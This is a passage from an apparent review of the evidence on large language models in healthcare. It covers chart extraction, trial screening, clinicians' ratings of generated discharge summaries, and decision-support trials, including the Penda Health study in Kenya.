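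The formula also can't identify which patients are false positives. Someone has to read charts to find them, though far fewer than 10,000. If readers check the 925 selected patients and remove the 475 errors, the risk ratio in the example returns to almost exactly 2. The 50 missed patients barely affect it, because they are spread among more than 9,000 others. This correction works only if the missed patients resemble the ones the model found. If the model mostly misses mild cases, the study group will be sicker than the patients it is meant to represent.

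To estimate how many patients the model misses, reviewers also need to check some of the charts it rejected. Suppose they check one in five of the selected charts (185) and one in 25 of the rest (363), and find 90 patients with arthritis in the first sample and two in the second. The raw counts give a sensitivity of 90/92, or 98%. But each patient in the first sample represents five, and each in the second represents 25, so the correct estimate is 450/500, or 90%. *Validation of a software application using electronic health records for automatic detection* used weighted estimates for this reason when it tested a sepsis program, also not an LLM. One more missed patient in the second sample would lower the estimate to 86%, so a small check leaves considerable uncertainty.

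Researchers should also report error rates by subgroup. If 5% of patients at each of two hospitals have arthritis, and a model has 90% sensitivity at both but a specificity of 97% at one and 93% at the other because their notes differ, a study would find prevalences of 7.35% and 11.15%. Researchers might then look for a medical explanation for a difference that doesn't exist. *ELEVATE-GenAI* (2025), a reporting guideline for health economics and outcomes research, recommends reporting accuracy against human benchmarks and checking fairness across populations. Such breakdowns are not yet routine. Fuchs and colleagues had almost 6,000 patients but left an analysis by cancer type to future work.

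### Screening patients for trials

Trial staff usually start with a database query and then read the charts of the patients it returns, because many entry criteria depend on facts recorded only in notes. Ozan Unlu and colleagues tested a tool for this chart review, RECTIFIER, in a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in February 2025. RECTIFIER searches a patient's notes for passages relevant to each criterion and uses an LLM to assess whether the patient meets it. In an earlier test on stored records, it was 97.9% to 100% accurate across 13 criteria, compared with 91.7% to 100% for study staff, according to *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials*.

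The new trial took place within a heart failure study that was already recruiting. According to the registry entry, Mass General Brigham's *Manual Versus AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Screening Using Large-Language Models*, a query identified patients with heart failure who had recently seen one of the health system's clinicians. The researchers randomly assigned 4,476 of them to manual screening or to RECTIFIER. In the RECTIFIER group, staff briefly reviewed the charts the tool had accepted. Callers who did not know how a patient had been screened then invited eligible patients to join, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds*.

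| | RECTIFIER with staff review | Manual screening |
|---|---|---|
| Found eligible | 458 (20.4%) | 284 (12.7%) |
| Enrolled | 35 (1.6%) | 19 (0.9%) |

The primary outcome was the time to a decision on eligibility. HealthDay's *AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination* (2025) reports that patients in the RECTIFIER group reached that point at 1.78 times the rate of the manual group, and enrolled at 1.79 times the rate. This is good evidence that the tool sped up recruitment to this study, but the size of the effect on enrolment is much less certain. Because only 35 patients enrolled in the RECTIFIER group and 19 in the manual group, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from just above 1 to about 3.

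The outcome does not measure accuracy. Random assignment should have put about the same share of eligible patients in each group. The gap between 20.4% and 12.7% may mean that manual readers missed eligible patients or ran out of time, or that the tool and the brief review accepted some patients whom a full reading would have excluded. Similar shares of the patients judged eligible enrolled (7.6% and 6.7%), which gives no sign that the extra ones were poor candidates. But staff did not review the charts RECTIFIER rejected, so the trial can't show how many eligible patients the tool missed. The researchers found no significant differences by race, ethnicity or gender among those enrolled, though 54 people are too few to rule out such differences. Three of the researchers, including Unlu, hold equity in a company called AIwithCare.

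Not all later studies found that AI saved time. Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials* describes a randomised evaluation on hundreds of stored cancer records. Staff with AI support were more accurate than staff alone, and AI alone was the least accurate. The support did not significantly shorten the review, and the researchers warned that relying too heavily on it could introduce bias. Mendel.ai funded the study but had no role in its design or analysis. The institute's estimate of 10 to 20 additional patients screened each week is a projection, since the study used past records and enrolled nobody.

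TrialGPT, another screening system, cut screening time by 42.6% in a user study, but *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* notes that nobody has yet shown the same saving in routine work at trial sites. *Artificial intelligence in clinical trial participant recruitment and retention* pooled published results for AI tools in general, including older kinds. For identifying eligibility criteria, the pooled precision was 0.84 and the pooled sensitivity was 0.80, which means that a tool working alone would miss one in five criteria.

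### How much validation research data need

One can reasonably argue that research uses need less evidence than clinical ones, because clinicians don't prescribe drugs based on individual entries in a research dataset, and researchers have time to correct errors before they publish. If so, the scarcity of trials that Bin Tareaf and colleagues found in research support is not a major concern.

But research data do eventually affect patients. Liu and colleagues point out that registries guide clinical practice and inform health policy and regulation, and Chen, Alnassar and colleagues expect data extracted by LLMs to inform treatment guidelines. If a drug doubles the risk of a serious bleed but extraction errors make the increase appear to be only 50%, a guideline panel may judge the drug acceptable. Doctors who follow the guideline have no way to discover the error, whereas they could at least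 compare a faulty draft note with the chart.

The second argument is stronger on what is at stake, but it doesn't follow that every extraction tool needs a randomised trial. An audit of a few hundred charts would be a much better way to discover that a model's specificity is 95% instead of 99% than a trial that measured patients' health. The team would need to audit the dataset it is going to analyse, rather than rely on a published accuracy figure from another hospital, and carry the uncertainty into its results.

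Trial screening and quality feedback need more validation because their output affects individual people. *AI-based augmentation of oncology clinical trials* (Villa, Eadie and colleagues, 2026) calls for rigorous prospective validation of AI in cancer trials. For screening, that should include reading a sample of the charts the tool rejects, since a patient it wrongly excludes is never contacted about the trial.

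## Clinicians' ratings of generated summaries

Doctors write discharge summaries to tell a patient's general practitioner (GP) what happened in hospital and what needs to happen next. One stay can have many good summaries, so researchers ask clinicians to judge a model's summaries, usually alongside ones that doctors wrote.

### How the comparison works

Researchers choose finished hospital stays for which a doctor has already written a summary. They remove that summary from the record so the model can't copy it, then have the model write a new one from the remaining notes. Reviewers check both summaries against the notes. In a blinded study, they aren't told which summary the model wrote, because a doctor who distrusts the software or helped build it may score its work differently if they know. Reviewers who have read a lot of generated text may still guess from the style.

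Reviewers typically score qualities such as completeness and conciseness from 1 to 5, and in some studies they also count errors. Suppose amoxicillin gave Ruth Doyle a rash. In a draft summary, giving doxycycline as the cause would be an inaccuracy, adding a follow-up X-ray that nobody ordered would be a hallucination, and leaving out the allergy would be an omission. Some teams also score how much harm an error could do. Two studies at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), used a scale from 0 to 7 on which 4 means potential for permanent harm.

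All of this takes many hours of doctors' time, which is why researchers have often used automatic scores instead.

### Why word overlap is a poor measure

The most common automatic score is ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation). It compares a summary with a reference text, usually one that a person wrote. The simplest version, ROUGE-1, counts the words they share:

ROUGE-1 F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the reference + words in the summary)

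Take this 21-word reference:

> Ruth Doyle had pneumonia in the right lung and recovered on doxycycline. She must not take amoxicillin or any other penicillin.

| Summary | Shared words | ROUGE-1 F1 |
|---|---|---|
| The same two sentences without the word "not" | 20 | 0.98 |
| "Her pneumonia cleared with doxycycline. Avoid amoxicillin and all related antibiotics." | 4 | 0.25 |

The first summary could put her in danger, yet it scores almost four times as high as the second, which is safe. The formula gives "not" the same weight as each of the other 20 words. The gap is wider under ROUGE-2, which counts matching pairs of neighbouring words and gives scores of 0.92 and 0.

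The reference summaries used for automatic scoring can also contain errors. Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, found that 18 of the 30 studies they reviewed took the reference from the original document, and only seven checked that the references were sound. If a reference includes a doctor's mistake, a model that corrects it scores lower. ROUGE, an automatic score, was used in 24 of the 30 studies, but Bednarczyk and colleagues conclude that automatic scores correlate poorly with human judgement and cannot reliably show whether a summary contains what matters.

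### Thirty studies up to June 2024

Bednarczyk and colleagues searched five databases for peer-reviewed work published between January 2019 and June 2024. All 30 studies they included were retrospective, and 28 used real patient data.

Seventeen of the 30 studies (57%) summarised radiology reports. Most of these had a model write the "impression", the short conclusion at the end of a report, from the findings above it. Only three studies generated the hospital-course section of a discharge summary, which requires combining notes that many people wrote over several days. Half of the studies used intensive care notes from MIMIC, and 26 were in English. Bednarczyk and colleagues wonder whether researchers chose their topics to meet a clinical need or because the data were available. They doubt that anyone needs software to write the impression. One team named patients as its intended readers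 but generated impressions, which radiologists write for other doctors.

The review also counted which checks the teams had made.

| Check | Studies, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Automatic scores | 26 |
| Ratings by people | 20 |
| Blinded ratings | 6 |
| Analysis of the model's errors | 6 |
| Agreement between raters reported | 4 |
| External validation | 2 |
| Analysis of risks to patients | 1 |
| Assessment of bias | 0 |

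Ten studies relied on automatic scores alone, and so did both external validations. When people rated the summaries, they usually read between 2 and 50 of them. A sample of 50 is too small to find rare but serious errors. If reviewers found no such errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. Only three studies looked at usefulness to clinicians, for example by asking them to estimate how much time they would save.

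Only one of the 30 studies analysed patient risk. In that study, Van Veen and colleagues reported in February 2024 that suitably adapted models could outperform medical experts at summarising clinical text. Bednarczyk and colleagues dispute that conclusion because of how the team designed and evaluated its experiment.

Twelve of the 30 studies used BERT or a related model, and only seven used a commercial model, all from OpenAI. The review is therefore stronger evidence about research practice up to mid-2024 than about summaries from later models. Since then, several teams have run blinded comparisons on whole visits or hospital stays.

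### Errors in summaries from San Francisco

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith et al., 2025) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on summarising 100 randomly chosen adult visits to UCSF's emergency department. Of GPT-4's summaries, 42% contained hallucinations, 47% left out clinically relevant information, and 10% contained inaccuracies. One third had no errors of any kind.

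These are rates per summary, so they are higher than rates per statement would be. If a summary contained 30 statements and each had a 1.8% chance of being a hallucination, 42% of summaries would contain at least one. A hospital comparing products therefore needs to know which rate a vendor is quoting. The rate per summary is more useful to a doctor who has to sign the document, because it gives the chance that the document contains an error.

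Inaccuracies and hallucinations were most common in the plan, which contains instructions for the next doctor. Omissions were mostly in the history and the physical examination. A reviewer short of time should therefore check the plan for decisions that nobody made, and the examination for missing findings. Most errors were minor, with a mean harm score of 0.57 out of 7, but three scored 4 or more. The study did not compare these summaries with ones written by doctors, who also make mistakes.

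A second UCSF study, *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), made that comparison for inpatients. In it, 22 senior doctors reviewed the narrative part of discharge summaries for 100 randomly selected stays. Two of them read each text, without knowing whether a doctor or a model had written it.

| Measure | Model | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality, 1 to 5 | 3.67 | 3.77 |
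| Conciseness, 1 to 5 | 4.01 | 3.70 |
| Coherence, 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.01 |
| Comprehensiveness, 1 to 5 | 3.72 | 4.13 |
| Errors per summary | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Potential harm per error, 0 to 7 | 1.35 | 1.34 |
| Potential harm of the whole summary, 0 to 7 | 0.84 | 0.36 |

The reviewers had no significant preference between the model's summaries and the doctors', and the small difference in overall quality could easily be chance. But the model made 60% more errors. Its individual errors were no more harmful than the doctors', while the potential harm of a whole summary was more than twice as high, though still low for both. The model's better readability seems to have offset its lower accuracy and completeness, so a single quality score would have hidden the difference that matters most for safety.

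Counting errors is more useful if a team also sorts them by consequence. Omitting how many days Ruth Doyle coughed matters much less than omitting her allergy. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Pimenta and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method with four parts: a classification of errors, a procedure for comparing successive versions of the software, an assessment of the harm each error could cause, and a graphical interface called CREOLA. Bednarczyk and colleagues describe it as a risk matrix, which safety engineers use to combine the severity of a failure with its likelihood. A team using such a scheme can change its prompt, recount the errors and see whether the dangerous ones became rarer or only the trivial ones did. All seven developers of the framework list Tortus AI, a London company, as an affiliation, and they designed it around their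 own document-generation software, so counts by outside teams would be more convincing.

### Drafts from inside the record system

In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial tool at the university hospital in Groningen, the Netherlands. The tool is part of the hospital's Epic record system and used GPT-4o to write the hospital course in Dutch. Eight blinded clinicians rated 292 pairs of summaries from 16 departments, with two reviewers for each pair.

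The median total was 14 out of 15 for both the doctors' and the model's summaries. The model's were more concise but less complete, and correctness did not differ significantly. However, a median so close to the maximum leaves the scale little room to separate good summaries from adequate ones. The difference was clearer when the reviewers were asked whether they would trust each summary in routine care. Both said yes for 95.5% of the doctors' summaries (all but 13) and 85.3% of the model's (all but 43).

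The hospital in Mehri and colleagues' study had switched the tool on only for the study, and no doctor used its output in care, so they overstate their results when they present them as evidence that automated summaries are feasible in real clinical workflows. Their case selection may also have favored the doctors' letters. Only 300 of the 1,065 patients who left the hospital that week had a finished letter, and doctors who finish letters promptly may also write better ones.

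In ordinary use, a doctor edits the draft before signing it. A study at Yonsei University in South Korea tested this step with emergency discharge notes. According to JUCM, an urgent-care journal, six emergency physicians worked on 50 cases, writing 300 notes by hand and producing another 300 by editing a model's drafts. Raters scored the edited notes higher than the handwritten ones for completeness (4.23 against 4.03 out of 5), correctness (4.38 against 4.20), conciseness (4.23 against 4.11) and clinical utility (4.17 against 3.85). The unedited drafts scored higher still for completeness, at 4.34. The physicians may have cut details they considered irrelevant, or removed something useful. All the notes came from the same 50 patients, so the study covers a much narrower range of illness than the number of notes suggests.

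*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization* (2025) describes a similar simulation with a tool built into the record system. The model's drafts needed less editing than physicians' own texts to approach a set standard of quality, even though they contained more hallucinations. The physicians worked under artificial time limits, which may have affected the result. A draft with more hallucinations can still need less editing because correcting an invented fact takes only one edit, if the editor notices it, while repairing wordy or badly organised text takes many.

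### The Imperial College study

The largest comparison clearly favoured the model. *Clinician Acceptance of Large Language Model–Generated Discharge Summaries* (Goldsmith, Arribas and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, November 2026), a study by researchers at Imperial College London, used 1,294 real hospital stays. GPT-4o mini wrote the summary for half of the stays, and the other half kept their clinician's summary. Twelve doctors who routinely write discharge summaries assessed them without knowing which ones the model had written.

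Imperial College London reports that the doctors would have signed 92% of the model's summaries with no more than minor changes, compared with 70% of the clinicians'. They also rated the model's summaries higher for accuracy, completeness, clarity and tone, and found them less likely to contain potentially harmful gaps or mistakes. Some of the model's drafts contained incorrect information, and the researchers say that a clinician must review every one.

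The gap of 22 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. With almost 650 summaries in each group, random variation would move it by about four points in either direction. One weakness of the design, which the UCSF and Groningen studies avoided, is that no stay had both kinds of summary. A reviewer could not see, for example, that the model had left out a test result the clinician had included for the same patient.

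### Why the results differ

Newer models account for some of the improvement since the first studies. Kornblith and colleagues provide the clearest evidence because they had two models summarize the same visits. GPT-3.5 Turbo's summaries were error-free 10% of the time, and GPT-4's 33%. But a better model can't fully explain the London result, because that study used GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper version of the GPT-4o that Mehri and colleagues tested in Groningen, where reviewers trusted the doctors more.

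The prompt is another possible reason. Epic wrote one generic prompt for every department in Groningen, whereas the Imperial team had been developing its own prompts with local doctors. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (Goldsmith et al., 2026) describes that earlier work, which used GPT-4 and 52 cases. The researchers first watched doctors in training (residents) write summaries, to learn which documents they opened and what they took from them. Four residents then helped write the prompt. After the first round, the team removed some kinds of notes that the residents considered uninformative and added four good summaries as examples.

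The share of summaries that the residents refused to sign fell from 47% (20 of 43) in the first round to 18% (7 of 39) in the second. Between rounds, the team had revised the prompt, but it had also added "yes, with minor changes" to the original answer options of "yes" and "no". The share of plain "yes" answers barely changed, from 53% to 54%, so the new option may account for much of the drop in refusals. In a final test on nine unseen cases, too few to establish whether the prompt had improved, the residents refused one summary and accepted three without changes.

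Designing a prompt with clinicians probably helps, at least because they know what a summary should contain. It may also raise the ratings without making the summaries more useful, because residents at one group of hospitals share habits and preferences. Colleagues who trained in the same place will like a draft that follows their template, but reviewers from another region might rate it lower.

The doctors' own summaries seem to explain more of the difference.

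| Reviewers' verdict | Model's summaries | Doctors' summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Groningen: both reviewers would trust it | 85.3% | 95.5% |
| Imperial: the reviewer would sign it with minor changes at most | 92% | 70% |

The two questions differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable, but the models' figures are about 7 points apart and the doctors' about 25. The model may have done better than the clinicians in London largely because the clinicians' summaries there were poor. This might be because, as Goldsmith and colleagues explain, one clinician often has to write the summary for a stay that involved a whole team, under time pressure, with the facts spread over admission notes, ward rounds, operation notes and results.

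The comparison is fair even if the human-written summaries were weak, because those are the ones patients and GPs received. A hospital with similar summaries has good reason to try the software. One whose doctors already write careful summaries should expect a smaller benefit, or a loss of completeness like the one in San Francisco. Before buying the software, a hospital can cheaply check how good its existing summaries are by having its own doctors rate a sample.

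Models have done well most consistently on conciseness. They scored higher on it at UCSF and in Groningen, and Spangler (2026) reports in *Newsday* that researchers at Stony Brook University found AI better than doctors at writing "much simpler, more concise" plans for care after a hospital stay. Short summaries are easier for busy readers, but they can also be short because they leave something out.

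### What stored cases leave open

Reviewers check a summary against the record, so they can't usually detect an error that was already in the record. If a summary repeats the outdated metformin dose from Ruth Doyle's admission note, a reviewer might well mark it correct because it matches the note. The doctor who treated her could have asked her what she takes. A reviewer who has only the notes may also count something in a doctor's summary as a hallucination because she learned it at the bedside and never recorded it in the notes.

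Ratings also tend to exclude cases in which the software produced no summary. Mehri and colleagues left out six of their 300 eligible cases for this reason. At Imperial, the standard content filter blocked some records because it classified their language as violent, until the team installed a different configuration. Patients injured in assaults would presumably be among those affected. A fair estimate of how a tool would perform in use has to count these failures.

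The samples are also too small and too selective to measure rare harm. In the UCSF inpatient study, one of the model's 100 summaries scored 4 or more for potential harm, and none of the doctors' did. One case in 100 is consistent with a true rate from well below 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20. At a hospital that discharges 20,000 patients a year, a 1% rate would mean 200 such summaries annually. The study included only stays of three to six days, and longer stays leave more notes to reconcile.

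The ratings also don't measure how well doctors would catch the errors in practice. The UCSF team suggests that hospital doctors could use the drafts after reviewing them, but the study required its reviewers to look for mistakes. A busy doctor may read a fluent draft less closely, and doctors missed errors in a paediatric trial described in a later section. Live use can also have effects that the ratings don't measure, such as the lower burnout that TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports from a pilot at Stanford.

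The reviewers in London were doctors who write discharge summaries. GPs, who have to act on the summaries, may want different things from them. A hospital doctor may be satisfied with a clear account of the stay, while a GP needs to know who will arrange the next blood test. Imperial College London next plans to examine whether GPs find the generated summaries useful.

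## Decision support: simulated cases, stored records and live use

Decision support goes beyond summarising a record to advising on the patient's care. Du and colleagues classified 62.2% of the studies they reviewed as decision support, but the category covers at least five different tasks, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

### Five kinds of advice and where the data come from

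| Kind of support | Example for Ruth Doyle | Usual source of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis suggestion | Consider a clot in the lung as well as pneumonia | Notes that a doctor types or pastes in |
| Risk prediction | A 12% chance of readmission within 30 days | Structured fields, sometimes with report text |
| Triage | See her before the patient with a sprained ankle | The short history taken on arrival |
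| Treatment advice | Give doxycycline, not amoxicillin | Notes, plus passages retrieved from guidelines or older records |
| Alert | A warning when a doctor prescribes amoxicillin | The open record, which the software sends automatically |

A doctor who pastes a note into a chatbot decides what the model receives. Risk prediction usually starts instead from structured fields, such as laboratory values and codes, which a program turns into text. The layout of that text affects the result. Yang, Zhao and Shen (2025) compared four layouts in *EHRStruct*. Plain sentences helped models with calculations and a graph of linked items helped with lookups, but no layout consistently helped with predictions.

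In retrieval, a search program finds passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt, which gives the model access to more text than anyone could paste in. Some medical systems search only guidelines and textbooks. These list the recommended drugs for pneumonia, but the program has to search Ruth Doyle's record to find her reaction to amoxicillin.

### Randomised experiments with simulated cases

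In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 alongside their usual references, such as Google and UpToDate, a clinical reference site. The others had only the references. Scorers who did not know which group a doctor was in marked the proposed diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment, the estimated benefit was 2 points, but the true effect could plausibly range from a 4-point loss to an 8-point gain.

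GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, well above the score of doctors who had access to it. That figure comes from three runs on the same six cases, with a prompt the researchers had refined in advance. Goh and colleagues suggest that training doctors to write better prompts might help. Doctors may also have stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions, but *Augmentation or erosion* points out that the trial tested none of these explanations.

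The benefit was clearer in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, in which 92 doctors worked on five patient-management cases, again with or without GPT-4. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher and took about two minutes longer per case.

More recent experiments have tested more than a chatbot with a written case. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) studied 260 spoken consultations between 13 family doctors in Spain and patients simulated by GPT-4o, which answered only what the doctors asked. In some consultations, chosen at random, an assistant processed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses and further questions. *Large language models improve physician accuracy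 but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Doctors answered each question alone, then could change their answer after seeing CORA's answer and its sources.

| Experiment | Participants | Comparator | Result with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 50 doctors | Usual references | Reasoning score 76%, against 74% |
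| *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* | 92 doctors | Usual references | Score 6.5 points higher |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | 13 doctors | No references | Right diagnosis among the doctor's top three in 74.6%, against 62.3% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 46 doctors | The same doctors' first answers | 82.6% correct, against 70.8% |

The two studies with the largest gains also had the weakest comparators. The Spanish doctors could not look anything up when they worked without the assistant, and the dermatology doctors saw each question a second time only alongside CORA's answer. A textbook or more time to think might have produced some of the same improvement. The Spanish assistant also made consultations 10.7% longer, and its effect on the doctor's first-choice diagnosis was inconclusive. The study team's affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

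Most of these experiments are too small to detect modest effects. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026), for example, had a planned sample of 35 doctors per group, enough to detect a 16-point difference. Cusacovich and colleagues conclude from recent work that gains from access to a model may depend on training doctors in AI or on a workflow designed for collaboration. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* tested 60 doctors who had learned about AI beforehand.

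All of these experiments remain at level 1, because none of the doctors was treating a patient.

### When the key fact is buried in the record

People wrote and trimmed the cases that Goh and colleagues used. The editing made some of them medically harder, e.g. by replacing the name of a telltale rash with a plain description of its colour and pattern, but the text still included every important finding. Published case reports also supply the important findings, and McKinney and colleagues recommend testing on consecutive real cases so that unclear presentations are included. Hager, Jungmann and colleagues similarly note in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* that licensing exams don't test many of the skills needed in clinical decisions.

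Ruth Doyle's pneumonia would make an easy vignette. A 67-year-old woman has pneumonia, amoxicillin gave her a rash in 2019, and the doctor must choose an antibiotic, so any good model will avoid amoxicillin.

Now suppose she arrives at night, too breathless to say much, and the admitting doctor does not learn of the rash. The allergy field still reads "none known". The only trace in eight years of notes is a line in a 2019 clinic letter: "came out in spots on day 3, antibiotic changed". The drug's name is in that year's prescription table.

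A model that receives only the structured fields gets no sign of an allergy. The doctor could paste in tonight's note, but it doesn't mention the rash either. A search of her record for "penicillin allergy" could easily miss the letter, which contains neither word. In all three situations, the model could reason well from the information it receives and still recommend amoxicillin.

The loss of accuracy can be large. Suppose a search finds the old letter in 80% of such records, and the model gives the right advice in 98% of the cases where it has the letter. If it recommends amoxicillin whenever the search misses the letter, it will be right in only 78% of cases (0.80 × 0.98), whereas a test on vignettes would have put its accuracy at 98%.

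### Prediction and triage on stored records

Tests on structured records show that finding data and predicting outcomes are very different tasks. Yang, Zhao and Shen tested 20 models on 11 tasks for EHRStruct, with 100 samples per task from a synthetic dataset and 100 from real intensive care records. The results below are for two of the stronger models, which were tested on the synthetic records and given no worked examples.

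| Task | Measure | Gemini 2.5 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find entries that meet a condition (two tasks) | Accuracy | 98%, 58% | 79%, 51% |
| Count, average and add up values | Accuracy | 92%, 82%, 83% | 52%, 56%, 48% |
| Calculate from trends in values (two tasks) | Accuracy | 100%, 100% | 70%, 84% |
| Predict death | AUC | 0.587 | 0.556 |
| Predict disease | AUC | 0.541 | 0.532 |
| Recommend medication | AUC | No valid output | 0.510 |

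AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who doesn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1. The models here gave only yes-or-no answers, so their AUC equals the average of sensitivity and specificity. None of the 20 models exceeded 0.587 on any of the three tasks, and with 100 samples per task, even that AUC is hard to distinguish from guessing. Models marketed for medicine did worse than general ones.

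Yang, Zhao and Shen report very similar patterns on the real records. A low score doesn't prove that a model reasons badly, because the tables may have held little information about who would die. GPT-4o generated the questions and answers, although medical and technical reviewers checked them.

Training on real outcomes improves predictions. Researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the records of 42,160 patients from one large health system, using laboratory results, codes and imaging reports from around the time of a scan. Its AUC averaged 0.84 across four tasks: predicting death within 90 days, admission to intensive care within 30 days (0.86), readmission within 30 days (0.85) and choice of treatment (0.79). Without fine-tuning, the model scored 0.08 to 0.15 lower on the same kind of structured input, still well above the EHRStruct results. Fine-tuning therefore explains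 only part of the difference from EHRStruct, and the rest probably comes from the data and the tasks.

The team then tested the model at three outside health systems and found only modest changes in accuracy. This puts the work at level 3, which is stronger evidence than most extraction tools have. But AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients, not whether a figure such as "12% risk of readmission" is right, and McKinney and colleagues note that language models tend to be overconfident. The treatment score needs even more caution because stored records show how a patient did on the treatment she received, not how she would have done on another.

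Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, tested a model on old triage records by giving it 10,000 pairs of emergency patients with different urgency scores and asking which patient was sicker. Healthcare Dive reports that the model agreed with the recorded scores in 8,940 pairs, and that its accuracy reached 100% when comparing the most urgent group with the least urgent. Real triage is harder because nurses must assign each patient a level without a second patient for comparison, and must also rank patients who are about equally sick, which this test did not cover.

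### Four weeks in an emergency department

A decision support tool cannot help if doctors stop using it. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system*, published in *Nature Medicine*, reports a four-week pilot of SHAKED, a tool that combined several LLMs, in a specialist hospital's emergency department. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, gives the main figures. The researchers followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one of which had access to the tool.

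Expert reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no adverse events. With a sample of that size, up to about 5% of all outputs could still contain inappropriate advice. Patients stayed 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter with the tool, but this difference could be due to chance. Because only one unit used the tool and only one did not, it would also be hard to separate any effect of the tool from other differences between the units.

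Over the four weeks, use of SHAKED fell from 68% to 30%. Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue, because each additional hour on shift reduced the odds that a doctor would open the tool by 28%. At that rate, a doctor with a 68% chance of using it at the start of a shift would have about a 36% chance four hours later. This explains a decline within each shift, but it would explain one from week to week only if shifts kept getting longer. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have decided that the advice rarely added anything. The odds of use were about three times as high for radiology consultations.

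Uptake is also a problem for alerts, which interrupt doctors who did not ask for advice. *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance*, an abstract from May 2026, describes adding an LLM to COMPOSER, which predicts sepsis four to six hours before its signs appear. Clinicians accepted the revised tool more readily, and antibiotics were not delayed. That is useful if doctors had been dismissing correct warnings, but acceptance alone doesn't show that more patients recovered.

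### Patient outcomes in Kenya

The most direct evidence on patients comes from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in clinical medicine, provide much of the care. As an officer fills in the record, Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the notes and structured fields to GPT-4o without identifying the patient. The screen shows green, yellow or red for no, minor or critical concerns. The officer can follow the advice, copy parts of it into the note or ignore it.

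Penda and OpenAI first studied the tool in a quality improvement project covering 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent doctors who rated visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with access. Every clinician who answered a survey said the tool had improved care. However, the ratings could not show whether patients recovered better.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues measured recovery in a randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025 (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Doctors who did not know each patient's group then decided whether treatment had failed, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed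 unplanned care elsewhere or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis.

| Outcome | With AI Consult | Without | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55–1.08) |
| Admission to hospital or death | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) | 0.77 (0.30–1.94) |
| Correct antibiotic decision for fever | 61 of 145 (42%) | 79 of 170 (46%) | 0.86 (0.48–1.55) |
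| Appropriate diagnosis in the note | – | – | 1.74 (1.28–2.36) |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the note | – | – | 1.71 (1.25–2.34) |

An odds ratio below 1 means that the outcome was less common with the tool. Treatment failure was slightly more common with AI Consult in the raw percentages but less common after adjustment, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while another contributed 90 and 585. The adjustment accounts for this imbalance, but the interval still includes no effect. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

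The trial was designed to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit. Officers in the control group may also have learned from the tool before the trial started, since Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, studied its uptake at Penda's clinics as early as February 2024. If so, the difference between the groups would be smaller than the tool's full effect.

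The clearest gain was in the notes. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) presents this as better decision-making, but officers could copy the tool's text into the note, so some notes may have improved more than the care did. Antibiotic and malaria prescribing, which depends less on the wording of the note, did not clearly improve.

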